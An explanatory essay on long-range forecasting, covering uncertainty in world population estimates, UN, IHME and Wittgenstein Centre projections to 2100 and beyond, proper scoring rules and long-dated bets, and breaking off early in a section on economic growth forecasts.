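# Forecasting what cannot yet be observed: world population in 2100, existential risk and the arrival of advanced AI

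## How a question about 2100 differs from a question about today

Long-range forecasting means estimating what the world will be like ten or more years ahead. Demographers do it for population, economists for growth and climate researchers for emissions. Other researchers have tried to forecast events without precedent, such as existential catastrophe (human extinction or the permanent loss of humanity's long-term prospects) and the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people at most cognitive work. Some forecasters run models, some start from how often similar events have happened, and some rely on judgement. None of them can observe what they are forecasting, and most people who make forecasts about 2100 will die before the outcome is known.

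The United Nations (UN) puts the world's population at 8.30 billion on 1 July 2026, according to Statistics Times' *World population* (2026), and at about 10.2 billion at the end of the century, according to AP's *World population is projected to grow from 8.2 billion* (2024). Both numbers come from *World Population Prospects 2024*, which is still the current edition on the UN Population Division's website. The figure for 2100 is a projection, which is what a model yields if its assumptions about births, deaths and migration hold. The figure for 2026 is also a projection, since the edition came out in July 2024, but it is a very short one from a population that already existed.

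### Today's population is also an estimate

No one has counted all the people now alive. The UN's demographers work from more than 1,700 national censuses taken between 1950 and 2023, registers of births and deaths, and 2,890 sample surveys, according to a BBC article carried by the Brazilian news outlet A Gazeta (2024). Jakub Bijak, a demographer at the University of Southampton, told the BBC that calculating the world's population is an inexact science.

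Official estimates of world population differ. According to the UN, the population reached eight billion on 15 November 2022. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Global Population Estimates Vary but Trends Are Clear* (2023) gives the date as 26 September 2023, more than ten months later. At recent growth rates, that gap amounts to about 60 million people, less than 1% of the total. Tulsa Today's *Today is World Population Day* (2026) reports the Bureau's figure for July 2026 as 8.2 billion, again a little below the UN's.

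Anne Morse, the Bureau's demographer, attributes the discrepancy to countries that lack reliable registers of births and deaths and to populous countries, such as India and Nigeria, that had gone more than ten years without a census. The United Nations Statistics Division's *Results from the Third UNSD Survey on the 2020 Round* (2025) lists 204 countries or areas that held a census between 2015 and 2024, down from 214 in the previous round. PARIS21, a partnership that supports statistics in poorer countries, expected the round to cover about 78% of the world's people. Most of the rest live in India, which has about 18% of world population according to the UN figures for 2025 in TRT Haber's *Türkiye, dünyanın en kalabalık 18. ülkesi oldu* (2026). Nigeria last held a census in 2006, and according to allAfrica's *Nigeria Hits 20 Years Without Census* (2026) its exact population is unknown. The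 Democratic Republic of the Congo's only census, in 1984, counted about 30 million people, and Outlook India's *Missing Numbers* (2026) gives a current estimate of nearly 112.8 million.

In *Global gridded population datasets systematically underrepresent rural population*, published in *Nature Communications*, Láng-Ritter, Keskinen and Tenkanen (2025) raised the possibility that the error is much larger than 1%. Gridded datasets divide the earth's surface into small cells and spread census totals across them, often with the help of satellite images. To check the datasets without relying on a census, the researchers used dam authorities' reports of how many people they resettled when a reservoir flooded a valley. They compared 307 such reports from 35 countries with the number of people that five datasets placed inside the flooded areas. The datasets fell short by 53% to 84%. Since UN totals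 depend heavily on the same censuses, the researchers asked whether those totals also miss a significant part of the world's population.

The evidence does not show that the world total is too low by billions. Koebe, Letouzé and colleagues (2026), in *Billions uncounted?*, calculate that a literal reading of the rural findings would imply between 1 and 2.6 billion missing people. They think the mapping models mostly put people in the wrong cell, for example by assigning a hamlet's residents to the nearest larger settlement, which leaves the rural total unchanged. They also object to the sample. China supplies 203 of the 307 sites, and at one German dam only about 13 people still lived in the area at the time of resettlement, so an error of five or six people is a huge percentage. WorldPop's *Global population data experts refute claims of systematic rural underrepresentation* adds that the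 differences largely disappear once the comparison includes land up to five kilometres beyond the reservoirs. WorldPop has an interest because it makes one of the criticised datasets, but the original researchers have since conceded the main point. In a note added to Aalto University's *“Significant proportion” of world’s rural population missing from global estimates, says study*, they explain that they gave no figure for the world total, and that people whom the maps misplace may still have been counted. There is still real doubt about particular censuses, such as Paraguay's in 2012, which may have missed a quarter of the population.

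A government can reduce that doubt by paying for a census, but it cannot yet count the people who will be alive in 2100. The Congolese government has budgeted $192 million for its second census, or about $1.70 for each person it expects to find. Africanews (2026) reports pledges of nearly $210 million, while Outlook India puts the financing at 83% of what the census requires. More than 200,000 agents are to go out across 145 territories. Their count will have errors, but it will replace a guess that no census has corrected for 42 years.

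### Two tests

Questions of this kind can be sorted by whether the answer is already settled and whether anyone can check it before the people who need it have to act. These two criteria are independent, so there are four combinations.

| | Checkable in time | Not checkable in time |
|---|---|---|
| **Already settled** | How many people live in the DR Congo today? | How many people were alive in 10,000 BC? |
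| **Not yet settled** | Who will win Nigeria's general election in 2027? | How many people will be alive in 2100? |

Questions about the past can be hard to answer. The world's population in 10,000 BC can no longer change, but the earliest known census, in Babylonia, came about six thousand years later. Some datasets give figures for 10,000 BC, but these are reconstructions that no one can compare with a count. By contrast, the winner of the Nigerian election is still unknown but will be known within months of the vote.

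World population in 2100 fails both tests. The answer is not yet settled, which limits how good any forecast can be, and nobody can check it in time, which limits how well anyone can tell a good forecast from a bad one. The second column of the table also depends on who is asking. A historian in 2101 will find the population of 2100 no harder to establish than today's, but a government planning a pension system has to decide now.

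### What a forecaster has to do without

Only past events leave records. In *Time and Chance* (2000), the philosopher of physics David Albert offers an account of why records are so informative. Someone who reads a completed census form relies on the facts that it has writing on it now and that it was blank before the enumerator visited. Together those facts narrow down what happened in between. A forecaster can observe the present state of the world but not a later one, so she has to reason forward through everything that might intervene.

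Astronomers can date the eclipses of the 2090s because hardly anything disturbs the moon's orbit. Part of the population of 2100 is also already alive, since anyone aged 74 or older in the middle of that year must have been born by now. But no archive can show how many people alive today will survive until then, or how many children will be born to parents who do not yet exist.

Questions about 2100 also involve more than ignorance of existing facts. If a tossed coin has landed under someone's hand, anyone who has not looked should give heads 50%, and looking removes the uncertainty. Before the toss, there is nothing to look at. Statisticians use the word *epistemic* for uncertainty that more knowledge would remove and *aleatory* for uncertainty due to chance. Uncertainty about the present population of the DR Congo is epistemic, while uncertainty about the population in 2100 is a mixture.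 Demographers are unsure how many young girls live in Nigeria today, which matters for births in the 2050s, and a census would help. Whether a new virus will emerge in 2070 may be a matter of fundamental chance or only of ignorance that nobody could ever remove, but the distinction makes no practical difference to a forecaster if no obtainable evidence would reduce the uncertainty.

People can also change the answer to a question about 2100, but they can no longer change how many people were alive on 1 July 2026. Couples, governments and drug companies will all affect the population in 2100, and some of them may do so in response to a forecast.

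A question about 2100 may also be hard to settle even when the year arrives, because its wording is vague or the available data don't match it. Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, checked old long-range forecasts for accuracy and repeatedly could not tell whether they had come true. A 1967 forecast gave the United States about 232 million people aged 14 and over in 2000, but the researchers found two sources that disagreed substantially, one of which covered only people aged 15 and over. A 1980 forecast said that 400 cities would have passed one million people by 2000, but the count depends on where a city ends, and the available sources had no figures for exactly that year. In 1964, forecasters expected automation to have advanced to "sophisticated, high-IQ machines" by 2000, but did not specify whether a machine that did well on IQ tests and could do nothing else would count.

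Finally, forecasts of 2100 provide no timely feedback. Someone who forecasts rain every day gets 365 results a year and can correct overconfidence within months, but people who forecast 2100 will not learn within their working lives whether they were right. Researchers also cannot quickly discover which methods work at long range because, as Open Philanthropy points out, an experiment on forecasts of ten years or more takes at least ten years to produce a result. The best evidence about forecasting skill comes from much shorter questions. In the Good Judgment Project, a large forecasting tournament associated with the psychologist Philip Tetlock, most forecasts were for one to six months ahead.

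### Is there already a true answer?

Philosophers have long disputed whether statements about the future, such as a figure for the population of 2100, are already true or false. In chapter 9 of *On Interpretation*, Aristotle discusses the statement that there will be a sea battle tomorrow. If the statement is true today, the argument goes, nothing the admirals do tonight can prevent the battle, and if it is false today, nothing they do can bring the battle about, so they have no reason to deliberate. Aristotle thought this conclusion absurd. On the traditional reading, which some scholars reject, he avoids it by denying that the statement is true or false yet, although it is already certain that the battle will either happen or not.

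Philosophers who hold that such statements are already true or false reply that the argument makes a logical mistake. It is necessary that if the statement is true, the battle happens, but it does not follow that the battle itself is necessary. The statement is true because the admirals will choose to fight, and if they were going to choose otherwise, it would have been false all along. William of Ockham defended a view like this in the fourteenth century. It fits with eternalism, the modern view that past, present and future are equally real, and with ordinary speech, since people say after it rains that whoever predicted rain was right.

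Their opponents ask what could make the statement true on Monday if the state of the world on Monday leaves both outcomes possible. Jan Łukasiewicz responded in 1920 with a logic that has a third value between true and false. Awkwardly, this logic also makes "there will be a battle or there will not" neither true nor false. Richmond Thomason avoided the problem in 1970 by counting a statement as true only if it holds on every course that events could still take. The either-or statement holds on every course, although neither half of it does. Patrick Todd, in *The Open Future* (2021), keeps to two truth values and argues that "there will be a battle" and "there will be no battle" are both false while the matter is open.

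A forecaster can use probabilities whichever side is right. If the claim about 2100 is already true or false, "60%" expresses ignorance of which it is, as with the covered coin. If the future is open, "60%" expresses how strongly the present state of the world, so far as the forecaster knows it, favours one outcome. If Todd is right, the probability that the claim is true *today* is zero. The probability should therefore attach to the event, or to the verdict that a judge would give in 2100 under criteria fixed in advance. Forecasters call this verdict the *resolution* of the question. Every party to the dispute can agree that the judge would have evidence to examine, which is all that a bet or a score requires.

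### Scoring needs an outcome

To reach a figure like 60%, forecasters often begin with a *base rate*, which is how often an event has happened in a set of comparable past cases, called the *reference class*. For example, in the United Nations Statistics Division's survey, 47% of countries had moved the date of their census in the 2020 round, so 47% is a reasonable place to start when forecasting whether a country will move its next one. However, 51 of the 65 countries that moved the date gave the COVID-19 pandemic as a reason, so the 2020 round would be a poor match for a decade without a pandemic. The DR Congo's government authorised its census in 2009 and was still recruiting people to draw the census maps in July 2026, so the country's own history suggests a much higher figure. There is no formula for choosing a reference class, and when an event has never happened, it may be unclear whether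 it has a reference class at all.

*Calibration* is the match between a forecaster's stated probabilities and how often the events happen. If a forecaster is well calibrated, about 70% of the events she gives a 70% chance will happen. Measuring calibration takes many resolved questions. Good calibration does not by itself show skill, because a person can achieve it by saying 50% before every toss of a fair coin.

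The *Brier score*, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950, also takes account of how informative a forecast is. For a yes-or-no question it is the squared gap between the stated probability *q* and the outcome *o*, where *o* is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not:

(*q* − *o*)²

Lower scores are better. A forecast of 90% scores 0.01 if the event happens and 0.81 if it does not. A forecast of 50% scores 0.25 either way.

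The Brier score is a *proper scoring rule*, which means that forecasters get the best expected score by stating the probability they believe. Let *p* be the probability a forecaster believes and *q* the one she states. Her expected score is

*p*(1 − *q*)² + (1 − *p*)*q*² = *p*(1 − *p*) + (*q* − *p*)²

The term (*q* − *p*)² is zero only when she states what she believes, so overstating and understating her confidence both increase her expected penalty. If *p* is instead read as the real chance of the event, the equation also separates ignorance from chance. Then (*q* − *p*)² is the penalty for not knowing that chance, which study can reduce, and *p*(1 − *p*) is the penalty that even a perfectly informed forecaster should expect. For events with a real chance of 60%, this second penalty is 0.24, hardly better than the 0.25 of someone who answers 50% to everything. It would take hundreds of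 such questions to tell these two forecasters apart with any confidence.

All of this arithmetic requires the outcome, *o*. Someone who gives 90% to a claim about 2100 will score either 0.01 or 0.81, and nobody can yet say which. She can compute her expected score, 0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 0.81 = 0.09, but this only restates her own confidence. If she had said 99%, her expected score would improve to about 0.01 without her having learned anything. Researchers have devised ways to score forecasts before the outcome is known, but these use a substitute for *o*, such as other people's forecasts.

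### A bet on 2100

Where scores are unavailable, betting gives forecasters little incentive to be careful about 2100, because the payoff is so distant. Take a ticket that pays one dollar in 2100 if world population is then above 10 billion. Ana thinks this is 60% likely and Ben thinks it is 50% likely, so before discounting they value the ticket at 60 cents and 50 cents. At a real (after-inflation) interest rate of 4%, a dollar due in 74 years is worth 1/1.04⁷⁴ today, or about 5.5 cents. Ana should therefore pay at most 3.3 cents for the ticket and Ben 2.7 cents. Their ten-point disagreement would be serious among demographers, but it changes the ticket's value today by only about half a cent, which gives neither of them much reason to study fertility data.

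The stakes can be invested until the bet is settled. Suppose Ana puts up 55 cents and Ben 45 cents, and a trustee invests the dollar at 4% until 2100, when the winner takes everything. The pot grows to about $18.20, which at that rate is worth exactly one dollar today. By their own estimates, Ana has paid 55 cents for something worth 60, and Ben has paid 45 cents for something worth 50. The disagreement is again worth ten cents in total, and with larger stakes it could be worth spending an afternoon on.

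This answers the objection from discounting, but practical ones remain. A trustee who charged one percentage point a year would take about half the final pot. The trustee and someone competent to declare the result must also still be around in 74 years. Ana and Ben will probably leave any winnings to heirs unless they can sell their positions earlier. If they sell in 2040, say, they are partly betting on what other people will believe then. Someone who bets on human extinction could not collect if they won.

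## World population in 2100

Ana's bet pays out if more than 10 billion people are alive in 2100. The summary volume of the United Nations' *World Population Prospects 2024* gives a central projection of 10.2 billion for that year, with a 95% interval of 9.0 to 11.4 billion. It also gives an 80% chance that world population will peak before the century ends, with the central projection reaching about 10.3 billion in the mid-2080s. Demographers can be this specific because a population changes only through births, deaths and migration, and because its present age structure determines much of its change over the next few decades. The UN has published world projections since 1951, so some of its older ones can now be checked against actual populations.

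### Building a projection from age groups

Demographers project population with the *cohort-component method*, which follows each cohort (the people born in the same period) through time, rather than extending the curve of total population. They start with a table of how many males and females are alive at each age, work out how many will survive the next step, and move the survivors up the table. To get the number of births, they multiply the number of women at each childbearing age by the birth rate at that age. They then add immigrants, subtract emigrants, and repeat the calculation from the new table. The UN does this for 237 countries and areas, one year at a time.

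An invented island of 1,000 people illustrates the arithmetic, using four age groups and steps of 25 years. In this example, half of each group is female. Women have two children each on average, all while moving from the youngest group to the next. The share of people who survive each step is 95% for newborns and people under 25, 90% for those aged 25 to 49, 50% for those aged 50 to 74, and zero for those 75 or older. Twenty adults aged 25 to 49 immigrate and have no children on the island.

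| Age | 2025 | How to get the 2050 figure | 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–24 | 400 | 200 women × 2 children × 95% | 380 |
| 25–49 | 300 | 400 × 95% + 20 immigrants | 400 |
| 50–74 | 200 | 300 × 90% | 270 |
| 75 and over | 100 | 200 × 50% | 100 |
| **Total** | **1,000** | | **1,150** |

The population grows by 15%, even though two children per woman is slightly too few to replace the parents at these death rates. Immigrants account for only 20 of the extra 150 people. The rest comes from the island's age structure, because large young groups are moving into ages that used to have few people. Demographers call this *population momentum*. According to the United Nations, momentum will contribute 79% of the world's growth between 2024 and 2054, or about 1.4 billion people, and longer lives another 19%. Even if fertility everywhere moved immediately to the replacement level of about 2.1 children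 per woman, the world's population would keep growing for a few decades.

Fertility matters much more later on. Here is the same island over three steps, with an average of either 2 or 1.5 children per woman:

| Children per woman | 2025 | 2050 | 2075 | 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0 | 1,000 | 1,150 | 1,237 | 1,229 |
| 1.5 | 1,000 | 1,055 | 989 | 799 |
| Gap | 0% | 8% | 20% | 35% |

By 2050, lower fertility has reduced only the number of children and young adults. By 2075 there are also fewer mothers, and by 2100 fewer grandmothers. Readers can try this with real countries in an online tool from Our World in Data, which lets them choose values for fertility, life expectancy and migration. *Population projection tool* (Bachler, Mersmann and Ritchie, 2026) documents the tool.

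Forecasts of world population are more certain for 2050 than for 2100 because most of the people who will be alive in 2100 have yet to be born. Everyone who will be 24 or older in mid-2050 is already alive, so demographers only have to estimate how many of them will survive. The UN's 95% interval for the combined population of the 126 countries and areas that will probably still be growing in 2054 is 6.7 to 7.3 billion in that year and 7.4 to 9.7 billion in 2100. The interval's width grows from about 9% of the central figure to about 28%.

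### From half a child to 2,000 paths

The UN still publishes its older way of expressing uncertainty, a pair of high and low variants. According to the methodology volume of the UN's *World Population Prospects 2024* (2024), the high variant adds half a child per woman to the central fertility path in every country, and the low variant subtracts the same amount. The UN phases in the change, using 0.25 of a child for the first five years and 0.4 for the next five. In the 2013 edition, the variants ranged from 6.8 billion to 16.6 billion people in 2100.

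These variants have no probabilities attached, so a government cannot tell whether the high one is a serious possibility or a remote one. They also exaggerate the uncertainty about the world total, because they assume that fertility in every country will miss the central path in the same direction for most of a century. In practice some of the errors would cancel. Suppose there are 100 countries of equal size, that the typical error (standard deviation) for each country's fertility is 0.25 children, and that the correlation between any two countries' errors is *c*. The typical error for the world average is then

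0.25 × √((1 + 99*c*) / 100)

If all countries' errors are perfectly correlated (*c* = 1), this is still 0.25. It falls to 0.025 if the errors are independent (*c* = 0), and to about 0.11 with a modest correlation of 0.2. The width of any interval for the world therefore depends heavily on how strongly countries' errors are correlated, which is hard to estimate from a few decades of data.

Since 2015 the UN has published probabilities alongside the variants, as Monica Alexander and Adrian Raftery recount in an interview, *Developing and implementing the UN's probabilistic population projections* (2024). Raftery, a statistician, developed the fertility model with Leontine Alkema and others. The model projects the total fertility rate, the number of children a woman would have over her lifetime at current birth rates, in two phases, decline and then recovery.

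In the decline phase, next year's fertility equals this year's fertility minus an expected drop, plus a random error:

*f*ₜ₊₁ = *f*ₜ − *d*(*f*ₜ) + *e*ₜ

The expected drop, *d*, depends on the current fertility level. Historically, fertility has usually fallen fastest soon after the decline began and more slowly as it approached two children. Statisticians estimate a separate curve for *d* for each country, using its own history and the histories of all other countries. They call the model *hierarchical* because of this two-level structure. It is *Bayesian* because it represents uncertainty about each curve as a probability distribution, which the data narrow. A country early in its decline has little history of its own, so its projection relies mostly on what happened elsewhere.

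The recovery phase starts when a country's fertility, averaged over five-year periods, has fallen below two children and then risen twice in a row. From then on the model pulls fertility towards a long-run level for that country, *m*:

*f*ₜ₊₁ = *m* + *r*(*f*ₜ − *m*) + *e*ₜ

Here *r* is a number below one that sets how slowly the gap closes. If *m* were 1.6 and *r* were 0.9, a country with 1.0 children per woman would have an expected rate of 1.06 a year later. Thirty-nine countries and territories had entered this phase by 2023. Their projected levels in 2100 average 1.62 children, with a 95% interval of 1.33 to 1.85. Editions up to 2010 assumed a long-run level of 1.85.

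A computer then draws 2,000 possible fertility paths for each country, pairs them with paths for life expectancy and migration, and runs the cohort-component calculation on each. The model correlates the errors of countries that share a border, a region or a former colonial ruler. Adding up the countries in each run gives 2,000 world totals. Leaving out the 50 highest and 50 lowest totals for 2100 gives the 95% interval. The chance of a peak is the share of runs in which the world total peaks before 2100, so an 80% chance means a peak in about 1,600 of the 2,000 runs.

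This interval leaves out uncertainty about past death and migration rates and about how many people are alive today, even though there are doubts about some censuses. The UN's statisticians also assume that whatever has driven fertility down will keep doing so, and they warn that wars, pandemics and economic crises are hard to predict.

The recovery phase is the most disputed part of the model. Every simulated path eventually enters it, but the model estimates long-run fertility only from the 39 countries where fertility has already turned up. South Korea, with fewer than 0.75 children per woman, is not one of them, so its data do not affect that estimate. An upturn also may not last. China, Italy and Spain are among the 39, but all three now have fewer than 1.4 children per woman.

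On the other hand, the recovery in the UN's central projection is small. In countries whose populations have already peaked, fertility rises to 1.4 children per woman by 2100, only about a quarter of a child more than if it stayed constant. The UN gives China at most a 0.1% chance of returning to 2.1 within 30 years. It justifies the projected recovery with past increases in Europe and East Asia and expected progress in gender equality and support for families. But it concedes that such increases are not universal, and it projects continued low fertility in the near term for countries that have shown no sign of an increase.

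### Why other groups get different totals

Two other groups publish world population projections. One is the Institute for Health Metrics and Evaluation (IHME), a research centre at the University of Washington. The other is the Wittgenstein Centre in Vienna, which works with the nearby International Institute for Applied Systems Analysis (IIASA). Both use the cohort-component method, and their totals stay close to the UN's until about 2050.

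| Group and year | People in 2100 | 95% interval | Children per woman |
|---|---|---|---|
| UN, 2024 | 10.2 billion | 9.0–11.4 billion | In 2100, 1.4 where population has already peaked and 1.89 where it will grow past 2054 |
| Wittgenstein Centre, 2023 | 9.9 billion | None; it publishes scenarios | 1.75 in the long run |
| IHME, 2020 | 8.8 billion | 6.8–11.8 billion | 1.66 in 2100 |

Stein Emil Vollset and colleagues at IHME published their study in *The Lancet* in 2020. They projected fertility from how many years women spend at school and whether women who want contraception can get it. As both improve in their projection, fertility falls to a world average of 1.66 children per woman in 2100, while the UN's figures imply roughly 1.8. The lower rate means about 8% fewer births per generation, and the gap compounds because the next generation also has fewer mothers. IHME projects that the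 world's population will peak at 9.7 billion in 2064, about twenty years before the peak in the UN's projection.

When IHME's study appeared, Asharq Al-Awsat's *World Population in 2100 Could be 2 Billion Below UN Projections* compared it with the UN figure of the time, 10.9 billion. The UN has since lowered its projection, and the gap is now 1.4 billion. IHME's interval contains the UN's, so the two forecasts are not strictly inconsistent, but they would lead to very different advice for Ana. If we treat the intervals as bell curves, the chance that more than 10 billion people will be alive in 2100 is about 60% under the UN's forecast and about 20% under IHME's.

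The Wittgenstein Centre's demographers divide each age group by education as well as sex, because women with more schooling tend to have fewer children in countries where families are large. Their long-term assumptions come from a worldwide survey of experts in 2013. The demographer Samir KC explains that a 2018 update largely kept those assumptions. The Wittgenstein Centre (2024) left them unchanged in its 2023 projections and revised only the trends leading up to them. The long-term assumptions therefore predate much of the recent fall in fertility, including China's.

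Education probably explains most of the remaining gap between the Wittgenstein Centre's projection and the UN's. The centre's total is probably lower because fertility in its projections for poorer countries falls faster as more girls go to school. Low-fertility countries are unlikely to be the reason, since the centre's long-run level of 1.75 children per woman is higher than the UN's average of 1.62 for countries in recovery. The gap was larger in 2014, when the centre's demographers expected about 9.0 billion people in 2100. They have since raised their figure, and the UN has lowered its own.

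The groups criticise each other mainly over fertility. IHME's researchers object that the UN's projected rebound in fertility is based on the experience of a few countries, and they prefer to model causes that governments can influence. In one of their scenarios, countries meet the UN's development goals for education and contraception, and the world's population in 2100 is only 6.3 billion. Wolfgang Lutz, who founded the Wittgenstein Centre, has long argued that demographers should treat education as a basic variable, like age and sex. The UN replies that its method implicitly accounts for past progress in education and contraception, since that progress has already affected fertility trends.

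In *Uncertain Population Futures* (2020), Stuart Gietel-Basten and Tomáš Sobotka, a demographer at the Wittgenstein Centre, questioned some of the IHME study's data and its results for particular countries. Alkema raised statistical concerns about how the study derived fertility from schooling and contraception.

Modelling the causes of fertility improves a forecast only if those causes are easier to forecast than fertility and continue to affect it in the same way. That is plausible for girls' schooling in countries where women still have four or more children. It is much less plausible where almost everyone finishes school and contraception is widely available, since fertility still varies a good deal between such countries. None of the groups has much evidence about these countries' long-run fertility, because few countries have had very low fertility for more than a generation.

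### Small differences over three centuries

In *Humanity after the peak* (2026), KC extends population projections to 2300, starting from the Shared Socioeconomic Pathways, a set of global development scenarios that climate researchers use. IIASA's *What will society look like after the world's population hits its peak?* (2026), an account of the published study from November 2026, reports results for four of the five pathways. KC left out the fifth, which describes a permanently unequal world, because his method has all countries converge on the same fertility and life expectancy.

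In the central scenario, population peaks around 2080, falls 2.4% by 2100, and then falls another 58% by 2300, to about 4.2 billion. The highest of the four scenarios has 1.6 times as many people as the lowest in 2100 and 16 times as many in 2300, when the totals range from about 1 billion to more than 15 billion.

Compounding accounts for most of this divergence. If women have *F* children on average and replacement requires 2.1, each generation is about *F*/2.1 times the size of the one before. Two centuries contain six to seven generations of 30 years. Over that time, a population would shrink to about 72% of its size at 2.0 children per woman, 30% at 1.75 and 11% at 1.5. KC's result for 1.75 is higher, at 42%, presumably because some countries start above that fertility level and people live longer. He tested 1.5 and 2.0 as alternatives. No one has evidence about fertility in the 2200s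 that favours any of these values over the others, so the results for 2300 mainly show what each assumption implies.

Raftery and Hana Ševčíková made a probabilistic projection for the same period, with a range of 2 to 26 billion, according to Population Connection's *Between 2 and 26 billion?*. A panel of experts they consulted objected that the model's lower limit for fertility was too high when many countries already had fewer than 1.66 children per woman. The researchers still did not let the world average fall below 1.2. At that level from 2250 onward, each generation would be about 40% smaller than the last, and they thought people would probably act to prevent extinction well before then. The bottom of their range therefore depends on a judgement about how future people would respond to a shrinking population, for which there is no precedent.

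### What successive UN editions projected

The UN normally revises its projections about every two years. These are its central figures for 2100 since 2011:

| Edition published | People in 2100 | Peak before 2100 in the central projection |
|---|---|---|
| 2011 | 10.1 billion | No |
| 2013 | 10.9 billion | No |
| 2015 | 11.2 billion | No |
| 2017 | 11.2 billion | No |
| 2019 | 10.9 billion | No |
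| 2022 | 10.4 billion | Yes, in 2086 |
| 2024 | 10.2 billion | Yes, in 2084 |

Our World in Data's *Peak global population and other key findings* (2024) describes the changes since 2019. The edition due in 2026 had not appeared on the UN Population Division's website by late October.

If a forecaster has used all the available evidence, nobody should be able to predict the direction of her next revision. Given what she knows now, the expected value of her next forecast should equal her current one. If she expects to lower her forecast in two years, she should lower it today. A long run of revisions in one direction therefore suggests that she is biased or slow to respond to evidence.

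The UN's totals are only weak evidence of such a bias. The figure has fallen three times in a row, but if each revision were equally likely to go up or down, three in a row would go the same way one time in four. The figure also rose between 2011 and 2015, and the latest one is almost back to the 2011 level. The UN's explanation for the recent reductions is more worrying, because it attributes the drop since 2013 partly to lower fertility than it expected in some of the largest countries, particularly China. If the next edition lowers the total again for the same reason, the pattern will be harder to explain by chance.

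The UN's estimate of the chance of a peak this century changed much more than its projected total did. *World population stabilization unlikely this century* (Patrick Gerland and colleagues, *Science*, 2014) put this chance at about 30%, using the UN's 2013 projections. In 2024 the UN put it at 80%. John Wilmoth, head of the UN Population Division, called this "a major change", according to the Los Angeles Times' *World population is projected to grow from 8.2 billion to a peak* (2024). The newspaper also quotes Tom Cassidy, a mathematician at Bucknell University whose research in the journal *Demography* found that a peak this century is likely.

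Over the same decade, the central figure for 2100 fell by only 6%. The probability changed so much because the projected curve is nearly flat at the end of the century. The central projection from 2013 was still rising slowly in 2100, and a small reduction in fertility is enough to turn that rise into a slow decline. A yes-or-no question such as "Will population peak before 2100?" can therefore make a modest revision look large.

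The change does not prove that the original 30% was unreasonable. Suppose a forecaster is well calibrated at every stage, and consider all the questions she starts at 30%. Of the events whose forecasts later reach 80%, at least 80% should happen. Since only 30% of all the events will happen, at most 30/80, or 37.5%, of the forecasts can reach 80%. Such a move should be uncommon among good forecasts, but not extraordinary.

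Gerland and colleagues also gave an 80% interval of 9.6 to 12.3 billion for 2100. The current central figure of 10.2 billion is about a fifth of the way up that interval. The UN's 2017 projection of 11.2 billion is just inside the current 95% interval, which has an upper limit of 11.4 billion. These comparisons show whether the UN's projections have been consistent with one another, but not whether the intervals are the right width, because the projections use much the same method.

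Projections can be checked against later population estimates only for recent years. In 2013 the UN projected about 8.1 billion people for 2025, slightly below its current estimate of about 8.2 billion. Part of the shortfall may reflect better information about the 2013 population, and longer lives or slower declines in fertility in some countries could also have contributed. A forecaster who judged the 2013 edition only by these first dozen years would have revised its 2100 figure upward, although that figure now looks too high.

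### How older projections turned out

In 1958 the UN projected a world population of 6.28 billion for 2000, within about 3% of current estimates for that year. A U.S. National Research Council panel found in *Beyond Six Billion* (2000) that nearly all the UN's projections of the world total for 2000, going back to the 1950s, had come within about 4%.

Projections for individual countries were much less accurate. According to the panel, the average error, ignoring its sign, was about 5% after five years and 17% after thirty. At short horizons, much of the error came from mistaken estimates of the starting population. In *Data Quality and Accuracy of United Nations Population Projections, 1950–95* (2001), Nico Keilman, a demographer at the University of Oslo, compared the UN's projections with later estimates. He found that poor data had contributed to the errors, which were a particular problem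 in Africa and Asia.

The world total was more accurate because overestimates for some countries cancelled underestimates for others. The same thing happened between 2013 and 2024, when fertility fell faster than the UN had expected in Kenya, Niger, Nigeria, Uganda and Zambia, and more slowly in Afghanistan, the Democratic Republic of the Congo, Ethiopia, Pakistan and Yemen. This cancelling doesn't help a planner who needs to know how many schools to build in Pakistan.

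Errors can also cancel within a single country. Keilman found that official forecasts in industrialised countries tended to predict too many young children and too few very old people, because forecasters assumed that birth rates would stay higher than they did and that life expectancy would stop rising sooner. These errors have opposite effects on the total population, so the total can look accurate even when a pension forecast based on the same figures would be badly wrong.

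The panel also used the UN's past errors, rather than a model of fertility, to construct an interval around the UN's central projection of 8.9 billion people in 2050. It gave a 95% probability that the population that year would be between 7.9 and 10.9 billion. The UN now projects about 9.7 billion for 2050, which is well inside the interval but roughly 800 million above the earlier projection, so the UN's long-range projections have been too low as well as too high.

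This record gives more reason to trust projections of the world total for the next few decades than for 2100. The UN published its first world projections only 75 years ago, so none that looks 76 years ahead can be checked yet. The dozen or so projections for 2000 are also less independent than they look, because they all concern the same year and later editions built on earlier ones. Over most of the years that can be checked, demographers mainly had to predict how quickly fertility would fall from high levels. The population in 2100 depends increasingly on what happens after fertility has fallen below two children per woman, and the past gives little guidance about that.

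## Economic growth and carbon emissions to 2100

Economists have no equivalent of the age table from which demographers start, since nobody has yet produced the goods and services that people will buy in 2050. Economists therefore forecast a growth rate and let it compound, so small differences in the rate become large differences in income. This table starts from an illustrative income of $20,000 per person in 2026:

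| Growth per year | Income per person in 2100 | Multiple of 2026 income |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | $42,000 | 2.1 |
| 2% | $87,000 | 4.3 |
| 3% | $178,000 | 8.9 |

Income in the bottom row is more than four times income in the top row. By comparison, the upper end of the UN's 95% interval for population in 2100 is only 1.27 times the lower end.

### Asking economists and extrapolating trends

In *Uncertainty in forecasts of long-run economic growth*, Christensen, Gillingham and Nordhaus (2018) asked economists how likely different rates of growth were in GDP (gross domestic product, the value of everything an economy produces) per person. Slides by Christensen (2015), from an earlier stage of the project, show that the survey asked for the 10th, 25th, 50th, 75th and 90th percentiles of average annual growth, for the world and for major regions. An economist who gives 1% as her 10th percentile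 thinks there is a one-in-ten chance that growth will be lower than that.

The study's main estimate of world economic growth up to 2100 is a median of 2.1% a year, with a standard deviation of 1.1 percentage points. If the distribution is a bell curve, growth has about a two-thirds chance of falling between 1.0% and 3.2%.

The other way is to extrapolate from past growth. Müller, Stock and Watson (2019), in *An Econometric Model of International Long-run Growth Dynamics*, used GDP per person in 113 countries, with data going back to 1900 for some of them. They first removed booms and recessions by fitting a straight line and a set of slow waves to the logarithm of each country's income. This keeps only movements that last about 15 years or more, and it reduces 118 annual figures to 17 numbers. They then split each country's log income, *y*, into two parts:

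*y*ᵢₜ = *f*ₜ + *c*ᵢₜ

Here *f* is a path common to all countries, which closely follows average income in the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. The other term, *c*, is country *i*'s position relative to that path. Poor countries tend to catch up in this model, but very slowly. For most countries, half of a gap takes between 78 and 502 years to close. The growth rate of the common path can drift, as it did when growth in rich countries slowed in recent decades.

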